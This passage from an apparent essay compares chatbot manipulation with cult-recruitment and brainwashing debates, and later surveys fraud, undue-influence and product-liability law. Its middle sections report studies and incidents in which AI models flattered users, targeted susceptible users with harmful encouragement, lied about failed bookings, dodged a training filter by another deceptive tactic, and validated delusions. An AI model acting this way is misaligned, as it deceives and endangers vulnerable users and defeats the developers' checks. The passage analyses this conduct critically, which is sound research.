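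| Klenk, using function | Yes, because near misses exist to keep people playing | Yes, if the group kept the method because it won members | Yes, if training kept the flattery because it won approval | Yes, unless it picks its methods to show buyers their reasons |
| Carroll and colleagues | Often covert and harmful, but the planning is its makers' | Planned, but covertness and harm are disputed | Incentive likely, intent uncertain, the rest varies | Intent more plausible, the rest varies |

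The accounts disagree most about the recruiter and the sycophantic chatbot, whose methods may both have been kept because they worked. Members of a group may try many ways of greeting strangers and pass on the ones that bring people back. After a few generations, a recruiter can be using a very effective method without anyone ever having worked out why it succeeds. His sincerity is a good reason not to blame him, but it doesn't explain where the method came from. Klenk's functional version is therefore more useful for tracing the source of an influence, while Susser and colleagues and Noggle are better guides to whether a person deserves blame.

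The sales chatbot can behave in ways its owner did not intend. In Google DeepMind's study, Gemini sometimes used manipulative tactics when it was given a covert goal but not told to use such tactics, even though it was instructed not to deceive anyone. An owner who tells a chatbot only to "sell" could therefore get one that uses guilt and false urgency without being asked to.

Researchers who measure manipulation by chatbots have often avoided the question of intent. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) calls a chatbot's output manipulative if it is likely to change someone's beliefs or behavior, does so by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information, and is likely to degrade the person's decision-making. Akbulut and colleagues later described manipulation as "deliberately" getting around a person's reasoning,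 but they counted tactics in the text, which someone can recognize without knowing whether they were used deliberately.

### How feedback training can select for influence

Feedback training can give a chatbot effective methods in much the same way as a group can hand them down to a recruiter. The process has four steps:

1. The model writes replies that differ partly by chance, and some are more flattering than others.
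2. Users give some replies a thumbs-up, or a second model predicts which ones they would like.
3. The training program adjusts the model so that replies like the approved ones become more likely. It uses the ratings but has no record of why people gave them.
4. The adjusted model talks to more users, and the cycle repeats.

Training can make a model flatter users without anyone intending it, because small advantages compound. If 1 reply in 100 is flattering at first, and each round of training multiplies the odds of flattery by 1.5, more than half of the replies will be flattering after 12 rounds. Bacteria similarly become resistant to an antibiotic without anyone breeding them for resistance.

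The same process can produce targeting. Suppose 2 per cent of users are susceptible, and 60 per cent of all users approve of an honest reply. Suppose also that 90 per cent of susceptible users approve of a flattering reply, but only 20 per cent of the rest do.

| The model's behavior | Replies that win approval |
|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 60.0% |
| Flatters everyone | 21.4% |
| Flatters only susceptible users | 60.6% |

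A model that flattered everyone would get very poor ratings, but one that flattered only susceptible users would get higher ratings than one that was honest with everyone. If a share s of users is susceptible, and they approve of flattery at rate f and honesty at rate h, targeting them raises the model's overall approval rate by s × (f − h). This gain is above zero however small s is, provided that these users prefer flattery and the model can recognise them. In practice, noise in training might obscure a very small gain.

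In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested whether training finds such strategies. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe. Other AI models played the users and gave the thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The simulated users discussed personal problems as if with a therapist, tried to book tickets, asked whether to do something harmful, or raised political questions.

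Within a few rounds, the model began doing things it had almost never done before. It encouraged drug use and violence when users said they were tempted. When its booking tool failed, it told users the booking had succeeded, which they could not check.

The researchers then made only 2 per cent of the users in the therapy setting susceptible to this kind of flattery. The model learned to encourage those users' harmful wishes while giving everyone else sensible advice. It could use background details to tell the two groups apart, such as a note that someone was gullible or relied heavily on the chatbot. The result held even when the notes did not call anyone gullible. The model trained this way scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, because those tests didn't include the people it had learned to target.

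Adding examples of safe behavior did little to fix the problem, even when they made up as much as three quarters of the training data. Another attempt used a second model to remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking setting, the trained model then didn't learn to lie, but it began talking users out of booking instead, for example by casting doubt on the weather at their destination.

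Williams and colleagues also had a trained model write out private reasoning before it replied. The reasoning nearly always justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good, and it often showed a willingness to deceive people for their benefit. This may not reveal the model's intent, because the reasoning a model writes doesn't always match the process that produces its answer, and this model had never been trained on its reasoning. The researchers think it had learned to justify whatever training had rewarded.

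The experiment is good evidence that feedback training can produce targeted manipulation that nobody asked for. Larger models from Google's Gemma 2 family developed the same kinds of behavior. The experiment can't show how often this happens in commercial products, because its users were simulated and the researchers decided what those users would like. The researchers called one of their settings unrealistic because the harmful choice always led to a good experience. Real users may well reward similar behavior, though, since users in Anthropic's study gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations that put their judgment at risk.

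### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A commercial model went wrong in a similar way the following year. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company changed the model's instructions on the night of Sunday, April 27, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

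OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* explained that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. A few days later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) added that the update combined several changes, including an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that these changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

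OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and the company's published rules for its models discouraged sycophancy. Some expert testers said the new version felt slightly off. But OpenAI's release checks included no test for sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI released the update because of their approval and later said this was "the wrong call".

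This suggests carelessness more than a plan, since a company that wanted to hook its users with flattery would hardly have withdrawn the update within days. But the company based its decision to release the update on the same kind of evidence that had probably helped cause the problem. If training on users' approval makes a model flattering, the model is likely to score well in a trial that measures users' approval.

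OpenAI's explanation is plausible but not as well supported as the result of a controlled experiment. The company called it an early assessment and linked the problem to the combination of changes, not to the ratings alone. Restoring the old version reversed all the changes at once, so the improvement doesn't show which one caused the problem.

Brooks spent three weeks with ChatGPT in May 2025, after the rollback, so the withdrawn update can't explain his case, although an earlier round of feedback training might. OpenAI also said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should discourage flattery that people regret, but Carroll and colleagues point out that training on long-term results gives a system more opportunity to manipulate. For example, a recommender might get someone addicted over many videos, which it couldn't do with one.

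Most recently, researchers have tried to protect users while they are being influenced. For *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 people seek advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden objective. Some used an interface that labelled the chatbot's manipulative tactics, explained how they worked and revealed the objective. Their beliefs moved 78 per cent less towards that objective than those of people without the interface.

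The result supports Susser and colleagues' view that hiddenness matters, because the influence lost most of its effect once people could see it. But the interface also explained how the hidden objective might harm them, so some of the drop may have come from good counterarguments. The researchers could reveal the objective because they had set it. When flattery comes from feedback training, a similar tool could label it, but any explanation of why it was there would be a guess.

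### Evidence that can stand in for intent

Even if investigators can't find anyone who intended an effect, they can ask what training rewarded. A company's records should list the signals it used and the weight it gave each. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) describes Xiaoice, a Chinese companion chatbot whose designers explicitly optimised it for the number of turns in a conversation. Its conversations averaged 23 turns, compared with nine in text conversations between people. Rewarding long conversations may teach a chatbot to use loneliness or infatuation if those keep people talking, even if no designer chose them as a means.

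The fact that a behavior is rewarded doesn't prove that training produced it. Carroll and colleagues note that models also learn from novels and internet text, which contain plenty of manipulation, so a chatbot that makes someone feel guilty for saying goodbye may only be imitating people. Training can also fail to produce a strategy that would have been rewarded.

Another test is whether the behavior changes with a user's susceptibility. Investigators can send a chatbot the same request many times and vary only one detail about the person, as Williams and colleagues did. Suppose a model gives harmful encouragement to 90 per cent of susceptible users, who make up 2 per cent of the total, and to 0.5 per cent of everyone else. Its overall rate would be only 2.3 per cent, which would hide the 180-fold difference between the two groups.

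A model can respond differently to different users for innocent reasons, just as a good doctor speaks differently to a frightened patient and a calm one. But it is suspicious if the model gives worse advice to the people most likely to reward it for doing so.

Changing the reward is the strongest test. A developer can train two copies of a model from the same starting point, one with users' ratings in the reward and one without, and compare them. If the flattery appears only in the copy trained on ratings, the ratings caused it.

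In the booking experiment, when a filter removed lying from the training data, the model learned a different way to avoid bad ratings. We often infer a person's purpose from this sort of flexibility, for example when a burglar who finds the front door locked tries a window. In the model's case, it is evidence that training selected for behavior that avoided bad ratings, but it doesn't show that the model had a plan. It does count against the idea that the original lie was a random error, because we wouldn't expect filtering out a random error to lead to another tactic with the same effect.

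The last thing to establish is what the developer knew and how it responded. A company that couldn't have foreseen an effect is in a different position from one that ignored its own testers. Once a company has good evidence of the effect and keeps the same reward anyway, it can no longer say that nobody chose the result. OpenAI's quick withdrawal counts in its favor, but its decision to overrule its testers counts against it. Whether such knowledge amounts to legal intent is a separate question.

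Researchers who studied religious groups never had anything as informative as a training record. The nearest equivalent was probably the internal literature that Lord Justice Ward used in the custody case about The Family, which he had only because the movement's opponents had obtained it. The organisations under suspicion also hold the training records. Carroll and colleagues observe that outsiders can rarely study a deployed recommender system without its owner's permission, which owners are reluctant to give when the results might embarrass them. OpenAI published an unusual amount about its update, but outsiders still can't rerun the training.

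If investigators found all this evidence, they could say that a company's training had produced a form of influence because that influence worked on susceptible people, and that the company had let it continue. This would be enough to identify the cause and demand a change. Accusing the company of intent would mainly add a judgment about somebody's character.

### Whether this stretches the word

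Someone could object that if intent isn't required, "manipulation" will come to mean any influence with a bad result. People normally use the word to accuse someone. If it also covers accidents and side effects, it will be a weaker accusation against real manipulators, and readers will imagine a schemer when the cause was only a badly chosen reward. The meaning of "brainwashing" widened in a similar way. Hunter used it for a programme run by a government with prisons, and within 30 years parents were applying it to a daughter's left-wing politics.

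Defenders of intention-free accounts can reply that they don't count every harmful influence as manipulation. Pepp and colleagues would require that the feature or behavior exist because of its effect on people. This excludes most bad advice, as well as the person who upset Daniel. The man who poisoned himself with bromide may have got the idea from ChatGPT, but there is no sign that training favored that answer because it led people to change their diets. If his account is right, the chatbot harmed him through an error. Flattery that survived training because users rewarded it would meet the requirement, even if it never harmed anyone.

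This reply deals well with accidents but less well with entertainers. A comedian keeps the jokes that get laughs and drops the rest, without caring whether they reveal reasons for anything. On Klenk's functional account, he seems to be manipulating his audience, and Klenk lists an overly broad category among the problems he has yet to solve. One solution is Carroll and colleagues' view that an influence is persuasion if the person knows about it and meaningfully assents to it. The comedian's audience assented by buying tickets to be made to laugh, whereas Brooks was asking for the truth.

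Covertness is not a sufficient test for manipulation, though. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, treat it as a useful proxy that fails in cases such as guilt trips, which can work on people who recognize them. A better safeguard against stretching the word "manipulation" is to require evidence, separate from the harm, that the influence bypassed or impaired the person's reasoning. Flattery that leads someone to overrate a theory he could have checked would meet that requirement, but polite encouragement to finish a homework assignment would not, even if the developer had trained the model to give it.

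Tarsney argues in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* that AI-generated content should be held to stricter standards than people ordinarily are. A stricter standard makes sense for a product that hundreds of millions of people talk to and that its maker can test before release. The standard can be a rule about what companies must prevent, so nobody has to decide whether a chatbot is a manipulator. For example, a company can remove a reward for flattery without settling that question.

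## When a person under influence still counts as choosing

Removing a reward for flattery leaves open how to treat the people a chatbot has already influenced. If a man talks to a chatbot all night, a relative, a doctor or a judge may still need to know whether he is making a choice that others should respect. Courts faced the same question about members of religious groups, and the test they found easiest to apply was based on how other people behaved.

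### The beggar and the mugger

In the 1987 brief, the American Psychological Association and its fellow signatories replaced free will, which nobody can observe, with a behavioral definition of coercion. They treated coercion as a feature of a person's surroundings and held that researchers can infer its strength from how far those surroundings narrow what most people do. In *Fishman*, Jensen borrowed their comparison between a beggar and a mugger with a knife, and likened recruitment without force to begging.

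This definition is useful because it doesn't depend on the supposed victim's account or on an expert's insight into her mind. It should produce the same result for a popular church as for a hated one. It also rests on things a court can examine, such as locks, threats and punishments.

A mugger's victim hands over her purse because that is the best option she has left, so the mugger hasn't overpowered her will. The signatories recognized this in a footnote about false imprisonment, where they wrote that a threat confines someone only because she rationally prefers losing her liberty to suffering the harm. Jensen missed it when he wrote that armed mugging can "overcome an average person's free will". Comparing a recruit to a mugging victim can show how bad the recruit's options were, but not whether she had lost the ability to choose among them.

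The share of people who respond the same way is also a poor guide to coercion when they all have the same good reason. Nearly everyone leaves a building when the fire alarm rings, and nearly everyone accepts a free upgrade on a flight. Judged by the count alone, the alarm is about as coercive as a mugger's knife. In a 1969 essay, the philosopher Robert Nozick distinguished threats from offers by whether they make a person's options worse or better than she could otherwise have expected. The mugger makes them worse, while the alarm only alerts people to a danger. To apply this distinction, someone has to judge what the person was entitled to expect, and counting responses can't settle that question.

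Deception is a harder case for the definition. Suppose recruiters invite 1,000 strangers to dinner and call themselves a community project. A hundred accept, but only 20 of them would have come if the recruiters had named their church. Because nine in ten people refused, the invitation looks no more coercive than begging, yet 80 of the 100 guests came because of a lie. To measure the lie's effect, a researcher has to compare how many people accept the deceptive invitation with how many would accept a truthful one.

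Delgado (1984), in *When Religious Exercise Is Not Free*, listed what recruiters often hid: that they represented a religion, which one it was, how much commitment it expected and what its members had to do. He thought that people recruited this way often hadn't given valid consent. Davis (1996), in *Joining a "Cult"*, answered that many groups hid very little. Hare Krishnas danced in the street in robes with shaved heads, and their movement made newcomers wait six months before joining because too many had been dropping out. She cited research that blames most of the deception on one Oakland-based branch of the Unification Church, which recruited David Molko. Delgado's objection therefore applies strongly to that branch, but not to every group that critics called a cult.

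The definition can also give the wrong answer for people who are easier to constrain than most. A flight of stairs can confine a man in a wheelchair, though it confines hardly anyone else. We can establish that he can't climb stairs before we see whether he leaves. The signatories wanted this kind of independent evidence before anyone called a situation coercive for a particular group.

The US Supreme Court considered a harder case in *United States v. Kozminski* (1988), about two men with intellectual disabilities who had worked long hours on a Michigan dairy farm for little or no pay. The justices held that the crime of involuntary servitude requires physical or legal force, or a threat of it. Juries could consider the men's disabilities only in deciding whether such a threat would have compelled them. According to *Cults and the Ideology of Individualism in First Amendment Discourse* (1989),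 Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wanted objective evidence that someone had been denied a choice before courts imposed criminal penalties. That concern justifies caution in criminal trials, but it doesn't show that only force or threats of force can trap someone. Congress later widened the law to cover threats of serious nonphysical harm.

### Robots and active converts

Ted Patrick, the first deprogrammer, had a simpler view of agency. In 1973 he told the father of Wes Lockwood, a member of a small Christian group, "You're dealing with a robot. A zombie." The sociologist Thomas Robbins quotes a prosecutor who called the Hare Krishnas "an army of zombies or robots". Davis points out that Lockwood had by then spent two and a half years in his group while living in a Yale dormitory, working part-time and passing his classes.

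Robert Shapiro, a legal scholar, contrasted robots with persons in the title of a 1983 article, *Of Robots, Persons, and the Protection of Religious Beliefs*. The 1987 brief cited the article to argue that the brainwashing theory conflicts with a basic assumption of law, that people are responsible for what they do. If intense peer pressure could excuse a convert, the brief said, it could also excuse a street gang member who commits violent crimes.

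Comparing a person to a robot frees them from blame, but it also implies that nobody has to ask what they want or keep a promise to them. Parents who described their children this way were usually trying to protect them, yet the description removed the main reason to listen to the children.

James Richardson, the sociologist who later applied the *Daubert* standard to brainwashing testimony, had drawn a similar contrast in *The active vs. passive convert* (1985). He explains it in his *Conversion* entry for the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society. In the older, passive model, conversion happens to people, because of some deprivation or trauma or because a group uses powerful techniques on them. In the active model, recruits are looking for something. They compare the alternatives, sometimes systematically, and negotiate what they will have to do and believe.

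Much of the research began with John Lofland's study of the early Unification Church. The model he published with Rodney Stark in 1965 mixed the two approaches. It included a person's long-term tension, whether he saw himself as a religious seeker, and whether he made friends in the group. Later tests gave the least support to the parts about predisposing strain. By 1978 Lofland was urging students to examine how people "go about converting themselves".

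*Paradigm Conflict, Types of Conversion, and Conversion Theories* (Kilbourne and Richardson, 1989) sorts theories by whether they treat the convert as active or passive and, separately, by whether they explain conversion by what happens within one person or between people. Separating these two questions is useful because someone can be searching for a faith and also be swayed by new friends. Davis quotes one member who studied the Unification Church's teachings for about eight months before he fully joined, and a Catholic nun who became a member before she had left her convent.

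Stories like these are strong evidence against the robot theory but weaker evidence that converts chose freely, because a person can actively build up a mistaken belief. Sharma and colleagues studied conversations in which Claude might have distorted someone's beliefs. They found that most users had sought validation and then built on it. Some constructed elaborate stories about spies, and few tested their ideas against reality. These users would count as active on Richardson's scale.

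### Four tests of agency

Philosophers have proposed several better tests of whether a choice is a person's own. Four of them bear on these disputes:

- **Real alternatives:** could she have done something else at a cost she could reasonably be expected to bear?
- **Responsiveness to reasons:** would she have chosen differently if she had met a good enough reason to?
- **Access to relevant facts:** did she know the facts that mattered to her decision, or could she easily have found them out?
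- **Endorsement on reflection:** would she stand by the choice after thinking calmly about it and about how she came to make it?

None of them is sufficient alone. Harry Frankfurt's well-known 1969 counterexample to the first is a man who decides for his own reasons to do something, unaware that a hidden controller would have forced him to do it anyway. He had no alternative, but he still seems to have chosen. The last part of the endorsement test addresses the worry that a deep enough influence could also produce the person's approval. John Christman therefore asks whether she would object if she understood how her desire had developed.

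The table applies the tests to four people. The two chatbot users are imaginary.

| | Novice in a monastery | Molko on his twelfth day | Contented user of a companion chatbot | User whose delusion a chatbot confirms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real alternatives | Yes, he may leave | Yes, but hours from the city | She can close the app, but may have little other company | Yes, he can close the program |
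| Responsive to reasons | Usually | Probably, though tired and disoriented | Usually | Poorly on this subject |
| Access to facts | Good, except about what decades of it will be like | Poor until that day, partial afterwards | Depends on what she knows about the product | Poor, because the chatbot adds false ones |
| Endorses the choice | He has years to decide | Unclear | Yes, as far as she understands it | Yes, emphatically |

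Davis's example of the novice is the writer Thomas Merton, who entered a Trappist monastery in Kentucky in 1941, at 26. The monks got up at night to chant, ate little and mostly kept silent, and their superiors restricted reading and visitors. Davis argues that the conservatorship bill New York's governor vetoed could have applied to Merton, since it covered groups that deprived members of sleep or food or isolated them from their families. For the bill to apply, the group also had to have used deception in recruitment, but she considers that "very much in the eye of the beholder", because no church can prove its claims about prayer.

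This last step is the weak point in her argument. A monk who tells a newcomer that prayer works believes it, but the recruiters who told Molko they had no religious connection knew that they did.

Merton's monastery also gave him time to decide. Catholic law requires a novitiate of at least a year, which the novice can leave at any time, and it invalidates vows obtained by force, grave fear or deceit. Merton took his final vows more than five years after he arrived. The life was much harder than anything at the Unification Church's farm, but he knew which group he was joining and could change his mind at each stage. A novice can't know what 40 years of silence will be like, but people who marry or have children face much the same uncertainty.

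### Molko's twelfth day

Molko's case is harder because he passes some of the tests on some days. Mosk records that Molko, on his second day at the farm, said he wanted to return to San Francisco. The recruiters told him he was free to leave and that a bus would go at three in the morning, then urged him to stay because important talks were still to come. A bus at that hour is an unattractive alternative, but most adults could have taken it.

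When he finally learned the group's name, he was confused and angry. The news mattered to him, which is some evidence that he was still responding to reasons. He then agreed to stay and try to work out his confusion. Over the following months, with the church's encouragement, he studied for the California bar examination and took it. This is strong evidence against the idea that he couldn't think. It is weaker evidence that he could reconsider the church, since a man can reason well about contract law while avoiding a question that frightens him, and by then the group had taught him that his parents were agents of Satan.

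He most clearly failed the test of access to facts, and learning the truth on the twelfth day only partly fixed that. He now knew who his hosts were, but he had spent nearly two weeks forming friendships with them that he might never have formed had he known from the start. A woman who learns after two weeks that her new boyfriend is married is in a similar position. She knows the fact that matters and can leave, but she may stay because she has become attached to him. Staying is her choice, though the boyfriend is still to blame for how she came to face it.

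I think this is the best description of Molko too. By the twelfth day he was probably choosing, in a situation the recruiters had created by lying.

### Two chatbot users

Suppose a widow talks to a companion chatbot for two hours every evening and says it makes her happy. If she puts it aside when her sister is ill, she is responding to reasons. If she has nobody else to talk to, her alternatives are poor, but the chatbot may not have caused that, and taking it away would leave her with fewer options.

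An outsider could most reasonably press her on the facts. She presumably knows she is talking to software. She may not know that the company can change the software's personality overnight, or that some companion apps pressure users emotionally when they say goodbye. Someone could tell her these things and ask a week later whether she still wants to spend her evenings with it. If she does, her contentment has passed a harder test than most people's habits face.

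The man with the delusion is just as sure of himself. Sharma and colleagues describe a group of conversations in which users who believed that someone was persecuting them asked Claude questions such as "am I crazy?" and treated its agreement with them as proof. They interpreted ordinary events, such as technical glitches, as further evidence of a plot. Such a user can close the program and endorses what he is doing, so he passes two of the four tests, but he could now accept almost nothing as a reason against his belief.

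Some users with false beliefs still respond to reasons. Allan Brooks responded when a second chatbot contradicted the first, so his main problem was that he had kept getting false answers to a sensible question. Someone like Brooks needs a reliable second opinion, while someone who treats every second opinion as part of a plot may need a doctor.

### What later regret can establish

A person's later regret doesn't settle whether a decision was really hers, even though she seems well placed to know. Molko rejected the church after three days with the deprogrammers who had abducted him. He may have seen clearly for the first time, or he may have adopted his captors' account of his past, and he would have expressed the same regret in either case.

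The 1987 brief added that former members have a motive to blame brainwashing, because it shifts responsibility for their decision to the church. Relatives who had paid for an abduction also needed to justify it. This is fair, but a member who has given up her career for a group has just as strong a motive to believe the sacrifice was worth it.

Sociologists found a related problem in converts' own stories. McKinnon notes that converts reinterpret their earlier lives, so they describe their past from a point of view that the conversion produced. Researchers have taken the unhappiness in these stories as a cause of the conversion. Leaving a group probably changes a person's view of her past in the same way. Her regret is good evidence that she has changed her mind, but it doesn't show which of her two views is more her own.

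Regret is more informative if it comes before anyone has offered the person a new explanation of what they did. Sharma and colleagues describe about 50 cases in which people sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached, mostly to partners, former partners or relatives. Many regretted it at once, without a deprogrammer's involvement, and said things like "it wasn't me".

But many of the messages had also led to a quarrel or a rejection, and people can regret a choice they made freely because it turned out badly. A comparison with people who wrote their own messages would help separate the two causes of regret. If 30 in 100 people regretted a message that a chatbot wrote and 25 in 100 regretted one they wrote themselves, the chatbot would account for only about 5 of the 30.

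Regret is also stronger evidence when it matches something the person wanted beforehand. Molko had asked at the bus stop whether the recruiters were religious. Tracy Leal, his fellow plaintiff, told her recruiters that she didn't want to get involved if they were religious. Neither concern came from a deprogrammer, so when they later complained about the lie, they were applying a standard they already had. Their statements that mind control had left them unable to refuse have no such support from before they joined. A chat log can contain the same kind of evidence if, for example, a user asked at the start for honest criticism and got praise.

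The absence of regret proves little about delusions, because someone who thinks he has exposed a conspiracy has no reason to regret the belief until he gives it up. In another group of about 50 cases, most of the users who had adopted false beliefs still held them at the end of the conversation.

### Anthropic's criterion of inauthentic values

Sharma and colleagues define disempowerment partly in terms of a person's own values, meaning lasting principles that guide her across many situations rather than passing preferences. In their example, a person who cares about a forest is deciding whether to support a development that would clear it. A chatbot pressures her, without her noticing, into thinking that economic needs should come first. They consider her value judgment "inauthentic" even if she has all the facts right.

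This concept has much the same difficulty as the overborne will. If the woman had simply heard a good argument about local unemployment and changed her mind, her old opinion, her new opinion and the development would all be the same. The only difference would be the word "pressures", which describes how she changed. Sharma and colleagues say that their concept concerns outcomes, but we can't tell from the outcome alone whether someone has lost a value or outgrown it.

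Because transcripts rarely reveal those values, Sharma and colleagues use expressions of regret or resentment as markers. A user whose values had changed completely would express neither. They found no confirmed cases of distorted value judgments, but they rightly say that a lack of markers doesn't rule distortion out. Saying the same about a particular user, though, would come close to the deprogrammers' habit of treating contentment as a symptom.

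The criterion is still an improvement on free will, because researchers can gather evidence about a person's values. They could ask volunteers to rank what matters to them a few weeks before discussing a decision with a chatbot. Afterwards, they could show the volunteers their earlier answers and the full conversation, and ask whether they had learned something or been pushed. The volunteers could be wrong, since they would be judging from their new point of view, but they would at least be answering the right question with the evidence in front of them.

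Sharma and colleagues also avoid one of the old mistakes by not treating deference as a harm in itself. People sensibly defer to doctors, and some choose to live under authority, as monks do. They judge deference by whether it leads someone to false beliefs, or to judgments and actions at odds with her values.

### Whether agency comes in degrees

The simplest description of people under influence is that their agency can be partly impaired and varies from one decision to another. Lockwood passed his classes at Yale, and a man who believes his chatbot is a prophet may still do his taxes correctly. English law treats mental capacity this way. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, a person lacks capacity only for a particular matter at a particular time, and an unwise decision isn't enough to prove incapacity.

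This view also explains why experts in the brainwashing cases could find evidence for both sides in the same person's life. Members' normal results on psychological tests count against any general loss of capacity, but they are little help in judging whether a particular recruit could have refused a particular request on a night without sleep.

There are serious objections to treating freedom as a matter of degree. Courts usually need a yes or no answer, such as whether a contract stands. A scale also has no obvious end. Jensen read Lifton and Schein as describing a continuum from extreme physical coercion to complete independence, with college fraternities, the armed forces, Alcoholics Anonymous and religious groups somewhere in the middle. If everybody is a little unfree, a worried parent can always find some impairment to point to. *Religious Totalism as Slavery* gives the usual case for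 intervening, that recruits are young, poorly informed and weakened by peer pressure, lack of sleep and guilt, but much of that would also describe first-year medical students.

The objections are good reasons not to reduce agency to a single score, but weaker reasons to deny that it varies by degree. A user who lacks one crucial fact and a user who can't respond to any fact might both score five out of ten, though the first needs information and the second may need treatment. Courts already set thresholds for things that vary by degree, such as drunkenness and maturity, and they can set different thresholds for different purposes.

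Where to draw the line between choosing and not choosing should depend on what someone proposes to do about the problem. Telling the widow how her app works requires no finding that her judgment is impaired, because she can ignore what she hears. Returning money someone gave because of a lie requires proof that the lie was told and that it affected the decision to give. Locking someone up requires far more, and doubts about how he came to his beliefs shouldn't be enough. Lifton, whose research supporters of the brainwashing theory relied on, wrote in 1987 that psychiatrists should show restraint about cults and "avoid playing God".

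### Believing people who say they are content

People who say they are content usually know best how they feel and what they would prefer to do next, but they have no special knowledge of what caused the feeling or of facts that someone has hidden from them. If a widow says that she is content with her evenings and that a chatbot has cured her depression, her sister can believe the first claim and still doubt the second.

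Relatives who doubt that someone is content can reasonably improve the conditions under which the person answers and ask again. They can supply a missing fact, make an alternative easier to take, or wait until the person has slept. They should decide beforehand what answer would satisfy them. In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas's family thought his order of begging friars disreputable, so they kidnapped him and held him for about a year. He went back to the friars as soon as he could, and by then his family had all the evidence they could reasonably want that he was sincere.

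## Legal rules that apply to chatbots without proof of mind control

A court can make a company pay for an injury without deciding whether the injured person still had free will. A car maker is liable for bad brakes even though the driver chose to drive, and a shop that lied about a heater owes a refund to customers who freely bought it.

Lawyers suing chatbot companies mostly rely on rules like these, arguing that the chatbot is a defective product, that the company was careless, or that it misled the public about safety. The European Union and several American states have also made rules for chatbots that apply whether or not a user lost free will. In a lawsuit over a death or a breakdown, the hardest requirement to meet is usually proof that the chatbot caused it.

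### Fraud and what the company said

The Unification Church conceded for the sake of argument that it had lied to David Molko and Tracy Leal on purpose, and disputed only their reliance on the lie. Someone suing over a chatbot would have more trouble proving intentional deception than justified reliance. Allan Brooks could show from his log that ChatGPT made false statements about his mathematical theory, but he would also have to show that ChatGPT knew the theory was worthless and meant him to rely on its praise. A court might still doubt that his reliance was justified, since ChatGPT carries a notice that it can make mistakes.

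A claim of negligent misrepresentation avoids part of this difficulty, because the speaker only needs to have lacked reasonable grounds for a false statement. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia applied this rule to Air Canada after its website chatbot wrongly told a grieving customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a discount after his flight. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay about C$800. Since January 2026, a California statute has barred companies from using a similar defence, that their AI caused the harm autonomously.

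Fraud law is easier to apply to what a company's staff said than to what its chatbot said, because people can know that a statement is false. On October 14, 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, mainly alleging that it had made unfounded claims about safety. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states allege whistleblowers' warnings should have made the company aware of the dangers. The states also cite the models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI worked to manipulate users and make them dependent. Florida had filed a similar suit in June.

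The states are suing under consumer-protection laws. These laws vary, but a state can often win without proving that any particular customer relied on the misleading statement, which makes the suits easier to win than a fraud claim. However, judges tend to treat vague words such as "trustworthy" as ordinary sales talk. Even a clear victory would mainly establish that OpenAI had misdescribed ChatGPT, and wouldn't show that ChatGPT had made any particular user delusional. No court had ruled on the suits by late October.

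### Undue influence without a gift

Undue influence is a legal ground for undoing a gift or contract obtained by abusing a position of trust or power. Judges applied it to religious groups long before anyone spoke of brainwashing. In *Allcard v Skinner* (1887), a woman joined an Anglican sisterhood, gave it her property, and later left and asked for what remained of the money. The sisterhood's rules had required her to obey its superior and barred her from seeking outside advice without permission.

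The English Court of Appeal found that a woman who had given money to her sisterhood had faced no pressure beyond its vows and rules. Because the superior had power over her, the law still presumed undue influence unless the sisterhood could show that she had made the gift freely and independently. The judges thought that she could have recovered the money if she had asked promptly, but she lost because she had waited about six years.

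In *Odorizzi v. Bloomfield School District* (1966), a California appeal court listed outward signs of undue influence. They include:

- raising the matter at an unusual time or place;
- demanding an answer at once;
- using several persuaders against one person;
- leaving him without an adviser.

The teacher in that case had been awake for about 40 hours when two school officials came to his apartment and pressed him to resign. The court described undue influence as persuasion that "overcomes the will without convincing the judgment", so the doctrine still partly depends on whether a person's will was overcome. But a judge can decide that from the circumstances, without an expert who claims to have detected the loss of will.

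Some of these circumstances resemble heavy chatbot use. A lonely person may confide in a companion app at three in the morning with nobody else to consult. However, a chatbot is a single persuader and seldom demands an immediate answer. The larger problem is that undue influence is a ground for undoing transfers, and most users have transferred only a monthly fee. A court could order the company to refund the fee, but the doctrine doesn't compensate users for weeks of lost time or a psychotic episode.

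The law of undue influence would fit better if an app persuaded a widow to buy expensive upgrades or leave money to its maker. In *Molko*, Mosk let Molko pursue his fraud claim and also seek the return of $6,000 he had given the church, he said, under undue influence. Attention and personal data are also valuable to a company, but judges have rarely treated them as gifts.

### Product liability

Under strict product liability, even a careful manufacturer must pay for injuries that its defective product causes. California has two tests for defective design, and a product fails the first if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), the parents of Adam Raine use this test in their suit against OpenAI.

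The other test weighs a design's risks against its benefits. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a case about an industrial loader, California's supreme court held that once an injured person shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. This rule greatly helps people who can't see how a company trained its model. OpenAI would have to defend its reasons for training ChatGPT on users' approval, and jurors could ask why it hadn't used a less flattering version, such as the one it went back to in April 2025.

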